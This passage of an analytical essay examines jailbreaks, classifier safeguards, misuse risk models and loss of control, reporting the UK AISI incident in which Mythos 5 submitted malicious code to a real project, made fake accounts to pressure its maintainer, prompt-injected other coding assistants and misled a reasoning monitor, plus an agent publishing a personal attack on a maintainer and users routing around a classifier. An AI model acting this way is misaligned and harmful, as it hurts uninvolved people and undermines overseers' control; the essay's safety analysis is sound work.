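Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the damage from a successful one. $f(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. A developer calculates this for a world without the model and a world with it, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

Jailbreak testing supplies only one of the inputs, the time $E$ that an attacker loses to the safeguards. In a simplified form, if a project takes time $t$ with an unrestricted model, then

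$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}(t+E)=p_{\text{unrestricted}}(t).$$

An attacker who has to evade a model's safeguards can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes longer. Suppose a project takes three months with an unrestricted model, evading the safeguards adds two months, and half of the remaining attackers give up each month. The safeguards then prevent three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have been completed, even though every attacker could have bypassed them with enough persistence. But if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the added time falls to almost nothing, and so does the protection.

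For the other inputs, experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. Tests of the unrestricted model help measure how much it improves attackers' chance of success. Clymer and colleagues also count account bans as lost time. Testers keep their accounts, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

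In one simulation using the model, the risk took three months to cross the danger threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attacks take time to prepare. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within a month would therefore act in time. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days. Struppek and colleagues note that a shared bypass can work indefinitely on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

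Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its results depend on how accurate the experts' guesses are. It is still useful because it shows what a claim about risk has to specify. A report that testers jailbroke a language model in seven hours gives an estimate of $E$ for skilled people, but not of the toy model's other quantities.

### Whether safety depends on context

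In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a model usually lacks the context to determine whether its output will be used for harm. They give the example of a phishing email that only asks an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model is never given, so a model that refused to write any such email would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too.

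They make the same argument about biology. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are general biology questions, so a model could be sure of not helping only by refusing all requests about bioengineering. They conclude that defences against misuse should mainly be downstream, where attackers try to use what the model produced. For instance, email scanners and lists of dangerous links work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

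If attackers can get help by asking innocent-looking questions, they don't need jailbreaks. Jailbreaks would then matter less than the argument suggests, even if misuse is as easy as people think. A model that nobody could jailbreak would also prevent less harm than its developer might hope.

Anthropic's investigations support much of this. After reviewing its five biology cases, the company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work with both beneficial and harmful uses. But Anthropic's remedy is to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, which gives the developer some of the context the model lacks and doesn't leave the whole problem to downstream defences.

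Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that some of the developer's safeguards can help. An analyst reviewing an account may even see the results of an attack, and the prospect of suspension or prosecution might deter people. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which they say a model should refuse to produce. Cullen's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replies that some measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so a general rule against either isn't helpful.

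Downstream defences work fairly well against phishing, and an email that gets through usually does limited damage. Amodei expects much less of defences against a biological attack, though he supports work on early detection, air purification and faster vaccines. The case for blocking requests is therefore stronger in biology, even if the classifier also blocks many harmless ones.

### Whether the information is available anyway

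Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet. They say the harder steps are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them, and spreading the weapon. If so, a jailbroken model that recites published facts gives an attacker little advantage.

Amodei replies that search engines never provided all the necessary information, especially the practical know-how. He worries most about a model that guides someone through a long process over weeks or months and helps when something goes wrong. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

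The randomised laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit to novices but was too small to rule out a doubling, so the size of the advantage is unclear even for 2025 models. The objection works well against a jailbreak that extracts a textbook fact, but less well against one that gives a person weeks of competent troubleshooting.

### What the quiet years show

People have shared jailbreaks publicly since the winter of 2022–23, and there is no public record of one leading to a catastrophe. Sceptics can reasonably ask how many years without such a catastrophe would count against the argument.

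The answer depends on how high the risk was supposed to be. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, three quiet years would still occur 73% of the time, since

$$0.9^3=0.729.$$

Four quiet years would occur 66% of the time.

Imagine someone who is undecided between a yearly risk of 10% and one of 0.1%, and gives each an even chance of being right. After three quiet years, the probability of the higher risk should fall only from 50% to

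$$\frac{0.729}{0.729+0.997}\approx 42\%.$$

If the higher estimate were 50% a year instead of 10%, the probability that it is correct would fall to 11%. The years without a disaster are therefore good evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weak evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, which would still be enormous.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence of low risk if the risk has been rising. If the chance of a catastrophe was 1% in the first year, 3% in the second and 10% in the third, there would still be an 86% chance of getting through all three years without one. Most of that record would come from older, less capable models.

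People on both sides of the debate also expected some years without an AI-assisted biological attack. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judged that AI at the time was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. Amodei thinks the risk is serious, but he would also bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He worries about the chance that accumulates across millions of people over several years.

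The number of failed attempts could be better evidence of the risk than the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose one attempt in 20 succeeds. A 10% yearly chance of catastrophe would then mean an average of about two attempts a year, or six in three years. The chance of hearing about no attempts in those three years would be about 5% if half of all attempts became public, and about 55% if a tenth did.

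Amodei says people have already used language models in attacks, but not in biological ones. Anthropic's biology cases don't count as known attempts, because the company doesn't allege that anyone intended harm. This near-absence of known attempts is some evidence that AI-assisted bioterrorism is rare. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how many foiled plots the police and intelligence agencies keep secret.

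Glazzard and colleagues offer a longer record. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, leaders warned that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, and in 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks. By May 2026, nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. If the chance of such an attack were 10% each year, the probability of 17 years without one would be only 17%.

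That is better evidence than three quiet years, and the explanation that terrorists prefer simple methods could apply to AI too. But the cyberattacks and weapons in those warnings still required a lot of skill. People fear that AI will make complicated methods simple to use, which past cases can't test directly.

### The least protected capable model

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security depends greatly on the least secure capable model that attackers can reach, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

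Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI, 12% with an unrestricted model A, and 9% with an unrestricted model B. Model A's developer then adds safeguards that reduce the chance of success with A to 2%. Because the attacker can switch to B, the risk falls by only three percentage points, to 9%, rather than the ten points that tests of A alone would suggest. If B's developer then adds equally good safeguards, the risk falls by another seven points, to 2%.

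Users can also combine models, as the developers of one life-science platform did after Anthropic's classifier blocked a request about a grant application. They wrote a test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. They used Claude to write much of the code, describing the task as reducing needless refusals.

Competition may keep some models poorly protected. Amodei reports that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. No rule requires companies to keep them, so he worries that developers will remove them to save money.

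One reply is that friction deters people even when it doesn't stop them. Amodei concedes that a project lasting months may demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have. But switching models adds little work to such a project. FAR.AI's toolkit found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 cheaply, and an attacker without the toolkit could start with published jailbreaks. Friction probably stops impulsive people more often than committed ones.

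Each refused request on a monitored service also gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker. FAR.AI describes a race to find a vulnerable model before attracting enough attention to get caught. Glazzard and colleagues note that an attacker's use of AI may give advance warning of an attack or provide evidence afterwards.

This works only if the attacker tries a monitored service. Someone who starts with a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, and public rankings show which services to avoid. Bans may not last either. After Anthropic banned the accounts connected to the blocked grant application, the platform's operator regained access within days and was using subscriptions registered to new identities within weeks. The records were still useful because Anthropic could share what it found with other developers and the authorities.

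The best reply is that the strongest model may offer help that no other model can. If unrestricted model A gave the attacker a 30% chance instead of 12%, and B still gave 9%, protecting A would cut the risk by 21 percentage points. Something like this may have happened when classifiers confined the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged much less useful for the work than a stronger one.

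Strong safeguards on the most capable model mostly delay an attacker until a less protected model can give the same help, and open-weight models are approaching the capabilities of the leading closed ones. The delay is more useful if governments use it to require screening of DNA synthesis orders and prepare for outbreaks, and if other developers use it to improve their own safeguards.

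## The argument from jailbreaks to loss of control

Some people also treat jailbreaks as evidence of a risk of loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users didn't intend. Unlike catastrophic misuse, this doesn't require a person who wants to do harm. They argue that developers work hard to make chatbots refuse certain requests, yet the chatbots still comply when someone phrases the request cleverly. In their view, refusal is a fairly simple behaviour to ask for, and if developers can't secure it, they probably can't give safe aims to a far more capable system.

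### Those who made the argument and those who rejected it

The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users had already talked the chatbot into explaining how to hot-wire a car and cook methamphetamine. Alexander wrote that even if readers didn't care about cars or drugs, it was perhaps bad that "the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs". He would have worried less if the companies had said they had a better technique in reserve.

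Developers have since added classifiers, which stop many more jailbreaks than trained refusals do. But this only partly answers Alexander, because a classifier blocks certain text without changing what the underlying model tends to do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, makes a stronger version of the argument. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* says that a few words are enough to jailbreak "all AIs to date". It lists this as evidence that a model's friendly manner reveals little about the "ocean of poorly-understood, complex, and disturbing behavior" behind it.

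Experts now need hours to jailbreak some models, so "a few words" understates the effort. But jailbreaks are a small part of MIRI's case. MIRI also cites tests where models resorted to blackmail or cheated, and quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". That difficulty would exist even if nobody had ever jailbroken a chatbot. It also doesn't explain why chatbots fail to refuse, because people can easily see whether a chatbot has refused.

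In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope wrote that the argument from jailbreaks made no sense, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". A developer who trains a model and a user who jailbreaks it are both changing its behaviour on purpose. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, replied on 1 December that he was much more pessimistic, though he welcomed the essay as a productive contribution.

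Alexander uses "control" to mean that a developer's limits hold no matter who is using the model, while Belrose and Pope use it to mean that a person can get the model to do what they want. In a jailbreak, the developer's limits fail, but the model still does what its user wants. If the fear is of a system that nobody can steer, Belrose and Pope are right that a jailbroken chatbot isn't an example of one. But their reply gives a developer no reason to think that limits set in training will last.

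It also assumes that a person is steering the model. But AI agents increasingly read text written by other AI systems, and one system can try to manipulate another.

### Three claims that the argument runs together

People who argue from jailbreaks to loss of control may have any of three claims in mind:

1. Safety training doesn't install rules that hold in every situation.
2. The model has hidden aims of its own.
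3. The model would act on those aims without an attacker.

Jailbreaks are strong evidence for the first claim. If training had installed a rule against explaining how to make nerve agents, the model would follow it however someone worded the question. Training seems to produce a tendency to refuse that is strong for requests like the training examples and weaker for others. The finding that refusals often depend on the first few words of an answer also supports this. This evidence doesn't show how often the tendency fails when nobody is trying to defeat it.

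On the second claim, jailbreaks are almost silent. Let $H$ mean that a model has hidden aims and $J$ mean that testers manage to jailbreak it. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(H\mid J)}{P(\text{not }H\mid J)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(J\mid H)}{P(J\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

The UK AI Security Institute's testers had jailbroken every system they tried by December 2025, so their chance of success is probably close to 1 whether or not a model has hidden aims. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden aims, and that testers would succeed 99% of the time if it does and 95% if it doesn't. A successful jailbreak should raise their estimate that the model has hidden aims only to about 10.4%.

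A jailbroken model's output is also poor evidence of hidden aims, because it is usually what the user asked for. Output that served a purpose the user didn't share would be better evidence. Mindgard's jailbroken Kimi model reportedly volunteered nefarious ideas, which could be a sign that it was doing more than obeying the user, but a model playing a villain would volunteer them too.

Jailbreaks can't test the third claim because every jailbreak has an attacker. An attack success rate would not include harm that a model did while carrying out an innocent request.

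### Both as failures to generalise

The most plausible link between jailbreaks and loss of control is that both are failures to generalise beyond training. Jailbreaks show that refusals don't reliably carry over to unusual wording. More capable systems will meet other unusual situations, such as tasks that last for weeks or access to unmonitored systems. If restraint carries over to those situations no better than refusals carry over to unusual wording, a model could cause harm without an attacker.

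This worry seems reasonable, since developers use many of the same methods to teach refusals and other kinds of restraint. But the phrase "failure to generalise" covers failures with little in common. One model might refuse a request in English but answer the same request written in a cipher, while another might be honest in short tasks but cheat in long ones. A developer could fix either problem without fixing the other.

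The source of the unusual input also matters. If an input from ordinary use has probability $q$ of making the model behave badly, the expected number of failures in $n$ uses is $nq$. An attacker's success hardly depends on $q$, because the attacker only has to find one input that works, even if it would almost never come up in ordinary use.

Jailbreak text found by automated search is the least likely to be typed by accident. If a jailbreak depended on one exact string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random string of that length would match it about once in $10^{94}$ tries. Its existence is therefore almost no evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use. Jailbreaks that use fiction, persistence or a long conversation are better evidence, because ordinary users also write stories, repeat themselves and have long conversations.

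Attackers also adapt to fixes. Fixing half of a model's weaknesses might barely slow down an attacker who can look for the other half, but it might halve the number of failures in ordinary use, where nobody is looking for them. Jailbreaks therefore probably exaggerate how often a model would go wrong on its own. But a low failure rate can still mean many failures. If one task in ten million went badly wrong, a billion tasks a day would include 100 such failures.

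The contrast between attackers and ordinary use is less sharp for AI agents because agents, like attackers, try another approach when one fails. The chance of at least one safety failure therefore grows with the number of approaches, as it does with repeated jailbreak attempts. If each approach had an independent 2% chance of leading to a situation where the model's restraint fails, 50 approaches would give about a 64% chance of at least one such failure.

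A difficult task can therefore test a model's limits in some of the same ways a persistent jailbreaker does. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, but the UK institute's experience with Claude Mythos 5 fits the general pattern.

### What Mythos 5 did

In July 2026 the institute gave several models a cybersecurity challenge: retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on and turned off the classifiers that normally limit help with cyberattacks. They hadn't told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

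UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

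The testers had asked the model to attack a practice target, but it chose to attack someone else, even though no user had jailbroken it. The model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so the harm might have been an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published in October, tested that explanation.

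They used the summaries a model writes of its earlier work so that it can continue a long task after running out of room for the full record. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words like "persona" with neutral ones. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. The model either resumed the task, with a simulator in place of the internet, or answered direct questions about the situation.

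With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking as often as before. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs, so an explicit prohibition worked far better than evidence of harm.

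Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

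Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although human programmers commonly use such assistants. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was finishing the task, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data, which could confirm it.

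### Whether the incident was a freak

The researchers built 100 simulated challenges to measure how common this behaviour is, and ran eight models through them several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the most common explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
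|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

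GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same dispositions might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could handle. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model correctly said in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

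Some models that rarely or never attempted an attack in this test often continued one in the other experiment, where they took over just before the malicious code was inserted. The earlier test also counted preparations for an attack, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the difference would make sense if models are more likely to continue a harmful course of action than to start one. Similarly, models with shallow refusals are more likely to continue a harmful answer than to start one. This is the most specific resemblance between jailbreaks and the Mythos 5 case, although it can't explain why Mythos 5 started so many attacks itself.

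Anthropic's own tests had similar results. In September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during other cybersecurity tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers made the environment look more real, the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

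### What the incident adds to the evidence from jailbreaks

The incident is evidence about how a model behaves without an attacker, which no jailbreak can provide. It also shows that a model's answers about right and wrong can be a poor guide to its actions. Most refusal tests ask a model a question and grade the reply. Mythos 5 attacked even though it would have done well on a test that asked whether the attack was harmful, at least after it had the relevant facts.

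The UK incident gives less support to the idea of hidden aims. Anthropic examined the four similar incidents and found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also called the behaviour misaligned and withdrew its earlier suggestion that the incidents were closer to operational failures. In the UK incident, too, everything the model did seems to have served its assigned challenge. So a system with no secret purpose can harm outsiders if it pursues an ordinary goal and gives too little weight to what gets in the way. People usually state the third claim in a way that depends on the second, but the incident shows that the danger can arise even if the second is false.

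It is unclear how far this extends to ordinary use. The testers had told the model to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It searched 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no other cases as severe as its four. But most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to reach outside systems, so the search can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

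At least one case occurred outside a test. According to Anthropic, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision. An agent's owner can give it standing instructions, so the attack alone doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from the model.

Other safeguards would probably have helped. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But a different monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's upload, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Unlike a jailbreaker, who has to fool a classifier on purpose, Mythos 5 misled the monitor through its own mistaken reasoning,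 with no sign that it was trying to hide anything.

### Evidence that could connect the two kinds of failure

If jailbreaks and unprompted misbehaviour have a common cause, models that resist jailbreaks should also misbehave less often unprompted, but the evidence so far doesn't fit this prediction well. Anthropic reported at release that Mythos 5 resisted attacks on agents about as well as Opus 4.8 and had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Yet in the UK institute's simulations, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code far more often than Opus 4.8.

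FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. That comparison is weaker, because the classifiers may explain Fable 5's result. A proper test would measure both kinds of failure in many models with their classifiers off, and control for differences in capability. A weak model can look safe on both counts because it can't read a cipher or carry out an attack.

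Training experiments would be more informative than a correlation. Anthropic reports that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test the model hadn't trained on. If the added exercises also made a model harder to jailbreak, that would be good evidence that biased reasoning and jailbreaks share an underlying weakness. If training against jailbreaks left the rate of unprompted attacks unchanged, developers would have little reason to treat progress on jailbreaks as progress on loss of control.

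Researchers could also compare what happens inside a model during a jailbreak and during an unprompted attack. Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harmful and still carry it out. This behavior resembles the effect of jailbreaks that weaken a model's refusal signal but not its harmfulness signal. Finding the same internal pattern during an unprompted attack would considerably strengthen the link between jailbreaks and loss of control. Finding a different pattern would weaken it, for example if the model stopped representing the target as a real person once it was working on a task.

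This behaviour is harder to study in newer models. Opus 5.5 never attacked in either of the institute's experiments, but it and other recent Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether these models have become safer or just better at recognising tests. Jailbreak testers mostly avoid this problem, because a harmful answer is usable even if the model knows it is being tested. To measure what a model does unprompted, researchers have to know how it would act if it thought the situation was real. This is part of why UK AISI calls such measurement "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring capabilities.

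## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 a jailbreak report led the US government to use export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5, a commercial AI model. It was the first time the government had used export controls this way, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS. The government and Anthropic agreed that someone had got past the model's safeguards but disagreed about how much that person had gained.

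### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Before the release, testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic says that none of them found a universal jailbreak. But CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's model card, the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

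Much of what happened next is known only from unnamed sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday night about a report by its own researchers, who had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon's spokesperson said on the record only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

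Accounts of Friday 12 June could all be true, but they give very different impressions of who was being unreasonable. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company was given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m., to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

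The directive itself is better documented. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and published a statement about it the same day. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

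On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

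### What the Amazon report contained

Most of the public information about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic, whose description of them changed. On 12 June, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities this way. On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

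Anthropic describes everything Amazon found as routine defensive work. Defenders do write demonstration exploits, for instance to prove that a flaw is real. But in July Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block, and it includes developing exploits. At least one of Amazon's results therefore seems to have been something Anthropic wanted to prevent, even if it was easy to get elsewhere.

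Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it asked to produce the exploit demonstration could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, low-priced model. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass. An attacker with access to those models would therefore have gained nothing from the results in Amazon's report.

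The comparison can't show how much more the technique might have produced. Weaker models should match the results whether the technique unlocked only simple tasks, or unlocked everything Fable 5 can do and the researchers happened to try it on code with simple flaws. A better test would use the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos 5, but it hasn't described a test of that kind. It also hasn't said how many tries each model needed, or whether the models were told where in the code to look.

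Some other evidence suggests that the bypass was narrow. According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested the safeguards in place before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, so it had no obvious reason to favour the company. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and even extraordinarily strong safeguards could have one serious gap.

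### The administration's case

The administration said little in public. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that he hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so that the government could lift the controls and Fable 5 could return to general release. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, which quoted the post, said officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse in the meantime. CNAS quotes the administration as saying the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

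A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the government would never have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

A reasonable argument supports this. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely. Amazon had found a gap in those safeguards, and nobody could know within a day how far it extended. Amazon also had a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which made a false alarm less likely. Anthropic would have lost some revenue and goodwill from a short pause, while a serious flaw left open could have helped attackers break into systems that other people depend on.

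Anthropic objected that the government was applying an impossible standard. It doubts that any developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks today, and it said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If that is right, every model can be jailbroken, so a government learns almost nothing from the fact that one has been. It needs to know what the jailbreak unlocks and how hard it is to find.

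The government did not restrict GPT-5.5, even though it was also among the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. CNAS reports that the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, within six hours of testing.

An administration official told Axios that the administration doesn't consider other models national security threats because they fall below the level of capability that Mythos set. That position is coherent, since a jailbreak of a weaker model may matter less even if it is universal. But it means the case against Fable 5 depends on the bypass giving access to abilities above that level, and nobody has published evidence that it did. Axios' sources said Amazon had reached portions of the Mythos model that posed a threat, but they didn't say which portions.

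The directive was also poorly matched to the danger. Its wording shut out allies and Anthropic staff, although an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. It covered Mythos 5 too, even though the reported bypass was of Fable 5's safeguards and only vetted partners had access to Mythos 5. Those partners lost a tool they were using for defensive security work. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specifics and the government had offered only verbal evidence, which would have made the problem harder to fix quickly. Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

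### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, was the most prominent outside expert to defend Fable 5 by name. After reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the model questions an ordinary defender would ask, which is how it is meant to be used. She argued that without such help from AI models, defence won't grow fast enough to keep up with attackers.

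In its July list, Anthropic also says that security experts have long favoured finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly, because the reports help defenders more than attackers. It says the US government has long taken a similar view.

That argument works best when the person who finds a flaw reports it. An attacker who finds one with a jailbroken model will keep it secret, so defenders learn nothing until they find it themselves or someone uses it against them. Defenders do have some advantages, because they own the code, can search it before release, and can protect every customer who installs a single repair. But these advantages depend on how quickly people make and install repairs, which a model can't guarantee.

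Moussouris's argument is therefore strong for the flaws described in Amazon's report, which Anthropic says were minor and already known, but weaker for rare flaws that only the best model can find. Anthropic seems to agree, because it tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find.

This rule is difficult for a classifier to apply because the same request to check code can uncover either a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for years, and the classifier can't tell which from the request alone. A classifier that also reads the answer is more likely to apply the rule correctly, but it still has to judge whether another model would have found the same flaw.

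### The safety margin

Anthropic's explanation of the bypass depends on the safety margin, the buffer of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a score for how harmful it looks. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 3, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer blocks everything above a threshold $\theta$, then

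$$\text{harmless requests blocked}=1-\Phi(\theta),$$

$$\text{harmful requests missed}=\Phi(\theta-3+d),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d$ is how far an attacker's disguise lowers the score.

With no disguise and a threshold of 2, the classifier blocks 2.3% of harmless requests and misses 15.9% of harmful ones. With a threshold of 1, it blocks 15.9% of harmless requests and misses 2.3% of harmful ones. If a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.5, the classifier misses 30.9% of harmful requests with the threshold at 2, but only 6.7% with the threshold at 1.

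A weak jailbreak against a classifier with a large margin therefore mostly unlocks harmless requests. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor kind, or at most reached ambiguous requests. This is plausible, but in the example some harmful requests get through even without a disguise, so a jailbreak that stays within the margin doesn't guarantee that the classifier blocks everything beyond it.

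### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were strong. The figure also covers only Amazon's technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other ways of asking for the same thing.

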